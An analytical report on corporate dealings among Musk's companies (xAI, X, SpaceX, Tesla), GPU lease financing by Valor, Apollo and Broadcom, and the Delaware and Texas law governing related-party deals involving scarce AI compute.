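X and xAI merged in March 2025 and became subsidiaries of a new parent, X.AI Holdings. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. He wrote that the merger would combine their data, models, compute, distribution and staff. Investors in both companies then owned shares in the same parent, so which subsidiary held a particular GPU no longer mattered to them.

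Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* reports that Tesla agreed on 16 January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in X.AI Holdings, although Musk had previously claimed that Tesla did not need xAI to build AI products. This was 10% of a $20 billion funding round that valued xAI at about $230 billion, so Tesla would own less than 1% of the company. Nvidia, Cisco, Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also took part. Tesla said that it had invested on the same market terms as the others, which is good evidence that it paid a fair price for the shares, but not evidence about the value of any chips, staff or data that had moved earlier. Tesla shareholders had been suing Musk since 2024 over the founding of xAI.

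Tesla and xAI signed a framework agreement at the same time as the investment. Tesla described it as a way of "evaluating potential AI collaborations" and said the agreement and the investment would help it put AI into physical products. By that description, the agreement set up a process for choosing joint projects and did not guarantee either company any compute.

In late January 2026, SpaceX was considering a merger with either Tesla or xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026). It chose xAI and completed the purchase on 2 February. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates the company's past accounts to include X and xAI, but not Tesla. It includes X and xAI because Musk had controlled both of them and SpaceX before the mergers.

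Tesla's right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares. Tesla completed the investment on 12 March, buying 18,990,195 shares at about $105 each, adjusted for a later share split. The stake is less than 1% of SpaceX, so if Tesla gave SpaceX $100 million of value, the stake would gain less than $1 million.

Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the government filings for that investment list Tesla as buying a stake in SpaceX from Musk. This is probably because US merger rules treat the person who controls a company as the party to the deal. Under those rules, control means holding at least half of the votes or having the right to appoint at least half of the directors, though company law can apply a broader test. Companies controlled by the same person do not have to report deals with each other, so Tesla's filing implies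 that Musk does not control Tesla under the merger rules, although he is its chief executive and largest shareholder. The� term "the same controlling owner" therefore fits X, xAI and SpaceX exactly, but Tesla only loosely.

### What connected companies can share

Companies with the same controlling owner can share much more than finished computing clusters. Outsiders have more trouble checking whether the supplier charged too little when the market price of what it shared is harder to find.

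| Resource | Example among Musk's companies | Market price for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finished clusters | xAI used X's data-centre capacity | Rent per GPU-hour |
| Places in the delivery queue | X took H100s that Nvidia had reserved for Tesla | No public price |
| Power equipment | xAI bought Tesla's Megapack batteries | Tesla's prices to other customers |
| Chip designs | SpaceX plans to run some AI software on Tesla processors | Licence fees, which vary widely |
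| Staff | Tesla engineers moved to xAI | Salaries, which leave out what the engineers learned at Tesla |
| Data | xAI trained Grok on posts from X | A small number of licensing deals |

Power equipment is the largest known trade between Tesla and the AI business. In 2025, xAI bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Megapacks, container-sized batteries that can smooth sudden swings in a training cluster's power use. Tesla also sells Megapacks to electricity companies, so its directors can compare the prices. Tesla is building a solar factory with a target of 100 gigawatts a year, partly to supply the AI data centres that SpaceX hopes to put in orbit, according to The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links*. Any price SpaceX pays for these panels may be harder to check, because there may be no other large buyer of panels for use in orbit.

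A company can move staff to an affiliate without recording any sale. Electrek has documented several cases of Tesla AI engineers leaving for xAI. Musk said that one of them, Ethan Knight, would have joined OpenAI if he hadn't joined xAI. Even if that is true, Musk had less reason than an ordinary chief executive to try to keep Knight at Tesla, because he also benefited when Knight went to his other company.

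Tesla recorded only about $0.3 million in 2025 for consulting and support provided to xAI. That would pay for one or two senior engineers at most, so any larger transfer of knowledge barely shows in Tesla's accounts. According to teiss, JPMorgan analysts called the "operational integration" of Tesla and SpaceX "already deep" and said the two companies share engineering talent and AI infrastructure, among other things.

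### Did xAI use Tesla's own training hardware?

Tesla has two main lines of training hardware, which it uses to develop software for cars and robots. The first, Dojo, is built around a chip of Tesla's own design. Tesla broke up the Dojo team in August 2025 but said in early 2026 that it would resume the work. The second, Cortex, is a cluster of Nvidia GPUs at Tesla's Texas factory and had about 50,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

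There is no public evidence that xAI ever trained a model on Dojo or Cortex. The 2024 reports about diverted chips concern GPUs that Tesla had ordered but not installed. JPMorgan's phrase "AI infrastructure" is too general to identify either system.

Tesla's related-party list is the best place to look for a rental of training hardware between Tesla and xAI, because Tesla's policy covers every deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. The list for 2025 and the first two months of 2026 mentions no such rental. However, Tesla describes its revenue from xAI as "primarily" from Megapacks, so some could have come from smaller items, and free use of a cluster would produce no revenue. The list makes a large paid rental unlikely but doesn't rule out a small or unpaid one.

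The list is more informative about whether Tesla bought compute from xAI. Tesla's expenses under all its commercial, consulting and support agreements with xAI came to $4.0 million in 2025. Even if all of that had gone to renting GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, it would have paid for only about 150 GPUs for the year. So Tesla did not buy a meaningful amount of training compute from xAI, though it could have received some without charge.

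### Terafab

Terafab is a planned chip factory that would supply both Tesla and SpaceX. Musk announced it in March 2026 as a $25 billion project, and the chipmaker Intel joined in April. The factory would make one type of chip for Tesla's cars and Optimus robots, and another for SpaceX's computers in orbit.

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus states a goal of "one terawatt of compute hardware each year", as quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. One terawatt is about 800 times the power of the computing equipment at Colossus 2. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a year's output would equal about 1.2 billion H100s, or roughly 60 times all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. This goal is too distant to count toward either company's expected supply.

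According to the same prospectus, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on "a general framework" and still had to negotiate the timetable, spending and ownership of intellectual property for each project. Neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project.

In July, Tesla reported progress on construction and equipment purchases for Terafab in Austin, according to S&P Global. In August, SpaceX and Tesla named a site in Grimes County, Texas, where they plan $16.8 billion of initial spending, more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and at least 3,000 jobs, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). That is more than 30,000 square feet per job, so the floor area is probably a long-term goal, while the jobs figure is for the initial stage. The companies were still planning the facility in October, according to Frank's *SpaceX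 And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

*Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes the factory's purpose as securing the compute that Musk's companies need. If it works, they will depend less on Nvidia's deliveries. But a new chip factory usually starts with low output, so someone will have to decide whether the first good chips go into Tesla's robots or SpaceX's computers. A contract could settle this in advance by dividing the output in proportion to what each company paid. Without one, Musk could end up choosing between his companies, as he did with the H100s in 2023. Tesla was already buying equipment two months after the prospectus described the financial terms as open, so its shareholders have a strong interest in how the companies divide the cost.

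### Macrohard

SpaceX is developing Macrohard "together with Tesla". SpaceX's prospectus describes it as a platform of AI agents that could do any office work done on a computer, and eventually run a whole software company. SpaceX plans to run the platform on both the most advanced processors available and cheaper Tesla processors. According to the prospectus, Macrohard was in the "very early stages" in May, and the companies had not agreed on the financial terms, who would own the technology or how long they would work together.

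In early December, Musk showed a related AI system called Groktimus, which controls a computer in real time and played a game in the demonstration. It combines the vision technology from Tesla's cars and robots with SpaceX's Grok model, according to *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026). Macrohard's agents would also have to control computers, but it is unclear whether Groktimus is part of Macrohard.

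Groktimus shows that the two companies are already combining their technology in one system, which makes the ownership question more pressing. If the product sells well, they will have to divide the income among Tesla's vision software, SpaceX's language model and the compute that trained each of them. They can agree on a fairer split before they know which part is worth the most.

### What a merger solves

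Before SpaceX and xAI merged in February 2026, SpaceX's investors would have lost money if SpaceX had given xAI cheap access to its resources. Those investors now own both, so SpaceX can move chips, engineers and money between its rocket and AI businesses as freely as Google does with DeepMind.

After a merger, new transfers between the two companies no longer matter, but the merger does not reverse earlier ones. The conflict becomes a single dispute over how many shares each side receives. If Tesla gave SpaceX $100 million of value and the two companies then merged at their true values, Tesla's shareholders would get $100 million less of the combined company.

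Tesla is still a separate company from SpaceX, with its own shareholders. Musk said in July that there was "more and more overlap, especially with Terafab", and in October both companies' boards formed special committees to consider a merger. He argued that a merger would allow closer work on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*), but also said that it was not certain (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). In late November The Wall Street Journal reported that the companies could agree on an all-stock deal by the end of the year (Pritchard, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*).

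On 3 December Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, who leads its committee, said that Tesla and SpaceX were still working through open questions about a deal. The companies had not reached an agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), and Tesla's shareholders would also have to vote on any deal. The combined company could be worth about $3.4 trillion, and Tesla's investors would exchange their shares for SpaceX shares.

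Terafab is the best argument for the merger. A single company would not have to divide the factory's cost or output between two sets of owners, and it could send each chip wherever it was worth most. Dow argues that Musk's real aim is more control than his 22% of Tesla gives him. The merger could serve both purposes, and SpaceX's share structure lends Dow's argument some support. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect most of the board, and Musk holds enough of them to decide shareholder votes. If Tesla's investors received ordinary Class A shares, they would no longer have to worry about Tesla's chips going to SpaceX, but they would have much less power to oppose other decisions.

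A merger with Tesla would still leave some of SpaceX's related parties outside the company. SpaceX's AI business makes lease payments to Musk Industries, a private company that Musk owns. The AI business also leases hardware for AI under agreements with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

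## Leasing chips through financing companies

Funds run by Valor Equity Partners raised money, bought GPUs and leased them to xAI. Valor neither makes chips nor runs data centres. A developer that leases this way gets the chips without paying their full price on delivery, but it still has to find a building, power and staff, because the financing company supplies only the hardware.

### How a chip-leasing vehicle works

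Financiers set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is to own the chips. Investors provide part of the money as equity, and lenders provide the rest as loans secured by the chips. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to the developer, often for about five years. It pays the lenders out of the rent, and the investors keep what is left. If lenders doubt that the developer can pay, a financially stronger company, often the developer's parent, guarantees the rent.

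*VCI Asset Holdings 2*, an investor summary by the asset manager Apollo, describes one of Valor's vehicles. In February 2026 the vehicle had $3.5 billion of debt led by Apollo and $1.9 billion of equity led by Valor, which together paid for $5.4 billion of GPUs and related equipment. The debt has a fixed interest rate of 7.375% and is due in February 2031. Under the five-year "triple-net" lease, the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. Nvidia helped pay for its own chips as the anchor investor in Valor's fund, according to Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026).

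A rough calculation shows how the rent divides. If the vehicle repays its lenders in 20 equal quarterly instalments, each instalment, in billions of dollars, is

$$3.5 \times \frac{0.07375/4}{1 - (1 + 0.07375/4)^{-20}} \approx 0.211$$

The first $211 million of rent each quarter therefore goes to the lenders. Another $95 million a quarter would return the investors' $1.9 billion by the end of the lease. Any rent above $306 million a quarter is profit for the investors, and so is whatever the chips are worth when the lease ends.

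| Party | What it gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chips without the full price up front | Owes rent for the whole term, even if the chips sit idle |
| Lenders | Fixed interest and first claim on the rent and the chips | The developer stops paying when the chips are worth less than the loan |
| Investors in the vehicle | The rest of the rent and, in some leases, the chips at the end | Old chips fetch little |
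| Guarantor | Cheaper financing for a company it owns | Has to pay the rent if that company cannot |
| Chipmaker | A large sale | Loses money on any stake it has taken in the vehicle |

Chips lose value quickly, so the lenders need the loan to shrink at least as fast. At the start, the $3.5 billion loan equals 65% of the hardware's price. After two years of equal instalments, it would fall to about $2.25 billion, or 42% of that price. If xAI had stopped paying then and the chips had sold for less than that, the lenders would have needed a guarantor to recover their money. An Apollo partner called the deal "downside-protected", but the protection depends heavily on xAI's credit as well as the chips' value.

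The lease terms determine who keeps the ageing chips when the lease ends. Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder, said that investors in the fund would receive quarterly cash and "upside through ownership of the compute assets", which suggests that Valor's vehicles keep the hardware. That upside may be small. If the market price of computing power halved every two years, five-year-old chips would earn about 18% of their original rent, and electricity costs would use up a large part of that.

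### SpaceX's leases from Valor

An xAI subsidiary called CTC signed three leases with Valor, in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reports that the leases oblige CTC to pay close to $20 billion and that SpaceX guarantees the payments. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director and a close friend of Musk, and he lent Musk $1 million in Tesla's early days. Valor's entities own about 7.3% of SpaceX.

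Valor collected about $885 million under the leases in 2025 and another $857 million in the first two months of 2026. Equal payments totaling $20 billion over five years would come to about $1.67 billion in five months. CTC had paid slightly more than that by the end of February, although it had not yet signed the third lease. The early payments are therefore probably larger than the later ones, or include deposits.

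SpaceX's prospectus shows about $9 billion of debt to Valor. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* relays a report by The Information that SpaceX's total debt rose from $14 billion to $23 billion in 2025. The report linked the rise to a $4.5 billion Valor lease deal. If that lease covered $4.5 billion of hardware, the first two leases together financed $9.9 billion, and early repayments would explain why SpaceX owed only about $9 billion. The $9 billion probably excludes the April lease, which would explain much of the gap between that debt and the $20 billion of payments. Interest accounts for some of the rest.

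CTC signed the first two leases before SpaceX acquired xAI, so SpaceX's board would not normally have had to approve them. By the time of the third lease and the guarantee, however, Gracias sat on the board of the company that would have to pay his firm.

Roytburg takes the guarantee as a sign that xAI could not get this financing on its own credit, and notes that xAI was paying 12.5% interest on other secured debt. But Apollo announced its $3.5 billion financing on 7 January, almost four weeks before SpaceX bought xAI. Apollo was apparently willing to finance the second lease before SpaceX owned xAI, unless it already expected the merger.

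The guarantee was still valuable because, according to Apollo's summary, it supported the debt's investment-grade rating, which marks a loan as relatively safe. Adding a guarantee to a signed lease makes the owner's income safer without giving the tenant any more chips. Unless SpaceX received lower rent or something else in return, it provided that safety to Valor and the lenders without compensation.

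### Why SpaceX records the leases as loans

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment and then rents it from the buyer. It counts as a failed sale-leaseback if the seller keeps control of the equipment, and accountants then treat the deal as a loan. They work through it in steps:

1. **Find out who controlled the equipment first.** Apollo says that the vehicle buys GPUs directly from the manufacturer, so xAI might seem to have sold nothing. Under US accounting standards, however, a tenant can count as the seller if it controlled the equipment before the financing company did, even if it never held legal title.
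2. **Decide whether the financing company gained control.** Control means being able to direct how the equipment is used and to receive most of its remaining benefits. The financing company usually fails this test if the lease covers most of the equipment's useful life, if the rent covers nearly all of its value, or if the tenant can buy it back on favourable terms.
3. **If the financing company gained control, record a sale.** The tenant removes the equipment from its accounts and records a lease.
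4. **If it did not, record a loan.** The tenant keeps the equipment in its accounts and records the financing company's money as debt. It divides each payment into interest and repayment, and writes down the equipment as it ages.

SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that CTC had kept effective control of the GPUs, according to Roytburg. Valor was therefore a lender, with the GPUs as collateral. The length of the leases may have been decisive, since five years is most of an AI chip's working life.

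Suppose a developer finances $1 billion of chips at 10% interest, with five yearly payments of $264 million. If the sale has failed, $100 million of the first payment is interest and $164 million is repayment. The developer also writes off a fifth of the chips' cost, or $200 million, so its first-year expense is $300 million rather than the $264 million of rent it would otherwise record. By the fifth year, interest has fallen to $24 million and the expense to $224 million. The five-year total is about $1.32 billion under either treatment.

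Roytburg infers that SpaceX and xAI designed the leases to keep the debt off the balance sheet and that PwC refused to allow it. This is doubtful because US accounting standards now require tenants to record almost every lease longer than a year on their balance sheets. A successful sale would still have left a large liability there, recorded as a lease obligation, which some investors worry about less than debt.

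Treating the leases as loans can raise a profit figure that many companies publish, earnings before interest and depreciation (the yearly write-down of equipment). Ordinary rent reduces this figure, but the cost of a failed sale-leaseback does not, because it is recorded as interest and depreciation.

### The missing assurance

Companies that deal with insiders often state that the terms are "no less favorable" than an unconnected party would have offered. SpaceX says this in its prospectus about its dealings with Tesla but not about the Valor leases, as Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out to Roytburg. Willens said that SpaceX includes the statement when it wants to, so readers may conclude that the Valor terms are worse than an unconnected party would have offered. In that case, he said, part of the rent could be a "disguised dividend" to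 Gracias.

Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, called the leases "deeply troubling" and the worst related-party deal she had seen in four decades. She and Willens noted that the prospectus does not state whether Gracias withdrew from the board's decisions on the leases. These omissions are relevant to directors' duties and disclosure rules, but neither proves that SpaceX overpaid.

An innocent explanation for the missing promise about market terms is that SpaceX had nothing to compare the leases with, whereas Tesla's Megapacks have other buyers. Apollo describes Valor's fund as one of the first institutional funds dedicated to buying and leasing GPUs, so there may have been hardly any market. SpaceX also inherited the first two leases from xAI and may have had no record of competing offers.

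Musk's interests also count against deliberate overpayment, because as SpaceX's largest shareholder he would bear more of the cost than anyone else. But if SpaceX overpaid by $100 million, Valor's entities would lose only about $7 million through their SpaceX shares, while the fund would gain the full amount. Gracias would share that gain with the fund's other investors.

Apollo and Nvidia's participation is limited evidence that the deal was fair. Both put money into the financing company and would benefit from high rent, which makes the loan safer and the equity more profitable. Their participation suggests that the deal was attractive to investors, but they had no reason to protect SpaceX from overpaying.

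### SpaceX's lease from an Apollo-managed company

SpaceX has since arranged a much larger lease with a company that none of its directors runs. On 24 October 2026 it signed a binding commitment letter with an entity managed by Apollo, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). The entity would buy GPUs in batches and lease each batch to SpaceX for 5 to 5¼ years. SpaceX would repay about $40 billion in total. Each quarter's rent would be one-twentieth of the financed cost plus fixed-rate interest.

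Let $F$ be the financed cost, $n$ the number of quarterly payments and $r$ the annual interest rate. If the lessor charges interest on the balance outstanding before each payment, payment number $k$ is

$$\frac{F}{n} + \frac{r}{4} \times F \times \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)$$

The October letter did not set the interest rate. If the rate were 8% and every batch started at once, the first payment on $40 billion would be $2.0 billion of principal plus $0.8 billion of interest. Interest falls as SpaceX repays the balance, so the twentieth payment would be $2.04 billion. Total interest would be $8.4 billion.

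The final deal was larger and its terms were stricter. Apollo and Goldman Sachs increased the offering of notes for the equipment after strong demand and priced about $44 billion on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). SpaceX signed the lease on 1 December. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) compares the lease with the October letter.

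| Term | Commitment letter, October | Signed lease, December |
|---|---|---|
| Amount financed | About $40 billion | About $43.6 billion |
| Paid before each purchase | Nothing | 15% of the batch's cost, up to $7.7 billion in all |
| Principal repaid each quarter | One-twentieth | One-nineteenth |
| Annual interest rate | Fixed, but not yet set | About 8.28% on average |
| Length of each lease | 5 to 5¼ years | About 5 years |

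Under the signed terms, the first payment would be about $3.2 billion if every batch were running. SpaceX would pay about $60 billion in total for $51.3 billion of equipment, excluding power, buildings and staff. It can then buy the chips for a nominal sum, so SpaceX, not the lessor, is left with the ageing hardware. Second Order by TKN describes the deal as "ownership paid for in instalments". If SpaceX ends a lease early, it owes the lessor the remaining balance plus compensation.

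The chips are Nvidia's Vera Rubin model, and SpaceX expects the leases to start in the first half of 2027, when the chips arrive. It has not named the data centres that will house them. The SpaceX division that sells compute, Grok and Cursor earned $7.56 billion from July to September 2026, and a quarterly payment of $3.2 billion would equal about 42% of that. Much of that income comes from Anthropic, which could leave within months, while SpaceX will owe rent on the new chips for about five years.

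Cape Fear Advisors wrote in October that an investment-grade rating on chip debt can rest on the credit of the borrower, the contracts the chips will serve or the credit of the chip supplier. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google are too easy to cancel to support five-year debt on their own. Unless Nvidia backs the payments, the investors who bought the notes are relying mainly on SpaceX's ability to pay from its whole business.

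The Apollo lease also provides a yardstick for the Valor leases. Suppose SpaceX pays Valor $20 billion in 20 equal quarterly instalments, each at the end of the quarter. The interest rate then depends on what the hardware cost:

| Cost of the hardware in all three Valor leases | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|
| $16.2 billion | 8.28%, the rate in the Apollo lease |
| $14.7 billion | 12.5%, the rate on xAI's secured debt |
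| $12.5 billion | 20% |

Valor could reasonably have asked for a higher rate than Apollo did. CTC signed two of the leases when xAI was heavily indebted and had no SpaceX guarantee, whereas the Apollo lease followed SpaceX's stock-market listing. But Valor's vehicles also seem to keep their chips, whereas SpaceX gets the chips for almost nothing under the Apollo lease. A rate well above 12.5% would therefore be hard to justify, especially for the April lease. If the first two leases financed $9.9 billion of hardware, the April lease would have to finance at least another $4.8 billion to keep the combined rate at or below 12.5%.

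Apollo is a repeat lender, since its funds also lent to Valor's vehicle, but it is not an insider. The 8.28% rate is still better evidence of market terms than anything in the Valor leases.

### Broadcom's notes for Anthropic

Anthropic gets some of its chip financing from Broadcom, which helps make the chips. Google designs the architecture and software of its AI chips, called TPUs. Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can produce and supplies parts such as the high-speed connections, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

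Broadcom helps to finance the hardware through AI XPV Platform, Anthropic's chip lessor, which it launched in June 2026 with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone. SiliconANGLE reports that the projects financed for Anthropic should bring more than one gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Broadcom aims for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, about 16 times the power of the computing equipment at Colossus 2.

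Broadcom also leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, according to Rijo. Anthropic can use the notes only to cover its quarterly rent and receives no cash for them. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity that will start to come online in 2027.

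The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic does not pay this interest as it falls due. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, and the next quarter's interest is then charged on the larger amount. Lenders call this payment in kind. A note with an original value of $D$ grows after $q$ quarters to

$$D \times \left(1 + \frac{0.09}{4}\right)^{q}$$

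If Anthropic repays nothing, a $1 billion note grows to $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five. At 13% interest, it would reach about $1.90 billion after five years. If Anthropic used the whole commitment by issuing 20 quarterly notes of $2.1 billion each, it would owe about $52 billion just after issuing the last one, including more than $10 billion of interest.

This arrangement lets Anthropic use chips while it grows rapidly and pay for them later, when it expects to have more revenue. Broadcom secures a customer and earns interest, but it may wait years for the cash. The sums are large even for Broadcom. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom's AI revenue from Anthropic would be $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, so the notes could cover as much as a full year of sales at the 2027 level.

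The $42 billion is the most Anthropic can borrow, not the amount it has borrowed. Anthropic has large reserves and can pay the rent in cash if it finds 9% too expensive. If it relies on the notes, Broadcom's risk would grow over time, because Anthropic's debt would increase as the chips lost value. Under the Apollo lease, SpaceX's debt shrinks every quarter as the chips age.

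## The duty to deal at arm's length

Suppose a listed company lends 10,000 GPUs to a private AI developer for $1.80 an hour each when the market rent is $3. One person runs both companies and owns 13% of the lender and 50% of the borrower. Over the 730 hours of an average month, the discount is worth

$$10{,}000 \times (3.00 - 1.80) \times 730 = \$8.76 \text{ million}$$

The discount is worth about $8.75 million a month. The controller loses 13% of that through the lender and gains 50% through the borrower, a net gain of about $3.2 million a month. The lender's other shareholders lose $7.6 million a month. Over a year, the discount moves about $105 million out of the lender, even though the lender's accounts may show a profit on the loan.

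US company law allows such a loan, but shareholders can challenge the terms, and a court may then have to decide what the price should have been.

### Finding a fair price when chips are scarce

Cost is the easiest measure to check. If each GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, and lasts five years, the hardware costs about $0.91 an hour. Electricity and staff might add $0.40, for a total of $1.31. No independent owner would accept $1.80 an hour if another customer would pay $3, even though $1.80 seems to give the lender a healthy margin.

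Market rent is a better measure, but it varies from deal to deal. Google agreed to pay SpaceX more than twice as much per GPU-hour as Anthropic had agreed to pay a month earlier, probably for newer chips. A controller who wants to favour the borrower can choose a low comparison, such as the hourly price of a five-year commitment, and apply it to a loan that the borrower can end at any time.

The hardest part to measure is what the lender loses by not using the chips itself. It gives up almost nothing if they would have sat idle, but if they would have trained its next model, a few months' delay could cost far more than the rent. Only the lender's managers can estimate this loss, and they report to the controller.

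These measures combine into a range of prices that two independent companies might accept. Per GPU-hour, let $m$ be the market rent, $s$ the lender's cost of finding another tenant, $k$ the running cost, $v$ the profit from the lender's own use of the chip, and $h$ the borrower's extra cost of renting elsewhere. The price $p$ should satisfy

$$\max(m - s,\ k + v) \le p \le m + h$$

If the rent is $3, search costs are $0.20 for the lender and $0.30 for the borrower, and the chips would otherwise be idle, a fair price is between $2.80 and $3.30. A price of $1.80 would be fair only if no outsider wanted the chips, perhaps because the lender could spare them for just two weeks. The lowest acceptable price would then be the running cost of $0.40.

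Now suppose the lender's own use would earn $3.50 an hour after running costs. Its minimum price rises to $3.90, which is more than the borrower would pay elsewhere, so an independent lender would keep its chips. In a shortage, lending chips can harm the lender even if the borrower pays the full market rent.

### Loyalty and entire fairness

Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty, which means they must put its interests ahead of their own. A controlling shareholder owes a similar duty to the other shareholders. Delaware courts have developed most of the US law on this, because most large American companies are incorporated there.

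Judges normally presume that directors acted honestly and on good information, and do not second-guess their decisions. This is the business judgment rule. When a controller stands on both sides of a deal, courts have traditionally applied a much stricter test called entire fairness, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the two parts in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Applied to the loan of GPUs, they raise questions like these:

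| What the court examines | Question about the GPU loan |
|---|---|
| Timing | Was the lender short of chips when the loan began? |
| Who proposed the deal | Did the lender have a reason of its own to offer the chips? |
| Negotiation | Did someone independent of the controller bargain for the lender, with the power to refuse? |
| Information | Did the directors see current rents and the lender's own plans for the chips? |
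| Approval | Did independent directors or outside shareholders agree before the borrower started using the chips? |
| Price | Was $1.80 within the range that independent companies would accept? |

The court judges the deal as a whole, so a bad process makes it harder to defend the price. If the defendants lose, the court can order them to pay damages or give up their gains, and can sometimes cancel the deal.

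Independent approval has long made such deals easier to defend in court. Under a 1994 ruling, approval by a committee of independent directors, or by a majority of the outside shareholders, made the plaintiff prove unfairness. A 2014 ruling restored the business judgment rule for buyouts in which the controller had agreed to both approvals before bargaining began. In 2024, *In re Match Group* held that the rule applies to other deals with controlling shareholders, including ordinary commercial ones, only if they meet the same conditions.

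### The ruling on SolarCity

In 2016, Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel installer, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla stock. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and owned roughly 22% of each company. If Tesla overpaid, he would lose about as much through one holding as he gained through the other. But he had other reasons to want the deal. SolarCity was short of cash, his cousins ran it, and SpaceX had lent it money.

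Tesla shareholders sued, seeking as much as $13 billion. The other directors settled for $60 million, which their insurers paid, and Musk went to trial. In April 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for him under the entire-fairness test, without deciding whether he controlled Tesla. But the judge criticised the process because Musk had pressed the board to make an offer and had spoken to its bankers about the deal, and the board had not set up an independent committee.

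Musk won because the price was fair. SolarCity had a stock-market price for comparison. Tesla's bankers discovered SolarCity's cash problems and advised a lower offer, which the board made. Robyn Denholm, whom the judge considered independent, led much of the board's work. About 85% of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported the purchase. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2023.

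A court could not test a private loan of GPUs so easily. SolarCity's shares traded every day, and its accounts were public. A chip's value to its owner in a given month depends on internal training schedules and on negotiations with customers who may never have signed. With weaker evidence about price, a court would have to rely more on how the deal was reached, which was the weak part of Musk's defence.

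### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware changed its corporate law on 25 March 2025, after companies had begun to leave the state. Fenwick's *Open for Business* traces the change partly to the Chancery Court's decision to cancel Musk's 2018 pay award. The new law, Senate Bill 21, protects a deal involving a conflict of interest if the company follows certain procedures, known as safe harbours.

Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21* explains that most deals with a controlling shareholder now need only one independent approval to qualify for Delaware's safe harbour. That approval can come from a committee of disinterested directors with the power to negotiate and refuse the deal, or from a vote of the disinterested shareholders. Only a deal that takes the company private needs both. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026),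 the safe harbour protects directors, officers and controlling shareholders from both damages and court orders against the deal. Without either approval, the defendants can still try to prove that the deal was fair.

The amendments also define a controlling shareholder more narrowly. A shareholder with less than half of the votes and no right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes and enough power to manage the company. The controller in the GPU example has 13% of the lender and would fall well short. Musk would too at Tesla, if it were still a Delaware company. Both would still owe duties as chief executives, but approval by informed, disinterested directors would normally protect the deal.

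A shareholder of Clearway Energy, a power company, challenged the law after Clearway bought a project from its controlling shareholder. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, he argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Chancery Court's power to give a fair remedy. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument on 27 February 2026. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that the ruling also lets the law apply to earlier deals, though not to lawsuits already pending in mid-February 2025.

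The main argument for the change is predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) says the *Match* decision widened entire-fairness review and concerned companies. Under *Match*, a controlled company needed a shareholder vote for full protection even on a routine supply contract. Votes take months, so holding one for every batch of chips would be impractical for a company that lends GPUs.

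The argument against it is that directors may be reluctant to refuse someone who can replace them or who runs the company. For that reason, the 1994 ruling kept the fairness test even for deals that a committee had approved. Senate Bill 21 also makes a director's independence harder to contest. If the board has found a director independent under stock-exchange rules, a plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to show otherwise. When a deal is as hard to price as a loan of scarce chips, much therefore depends on the few directors who review it.

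### Texas law and who may sue

Tesla became a Texas corporation on 13 June 2024, and SpaceX had moved to Texas earlier that year. Texas overhauled its company law in May 2025. Under Senate Bill 29, a shareholder of a listed company who sues a director or officer must overcome a presumption of good faith. They must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers, so an unfair price is not enough by itself.

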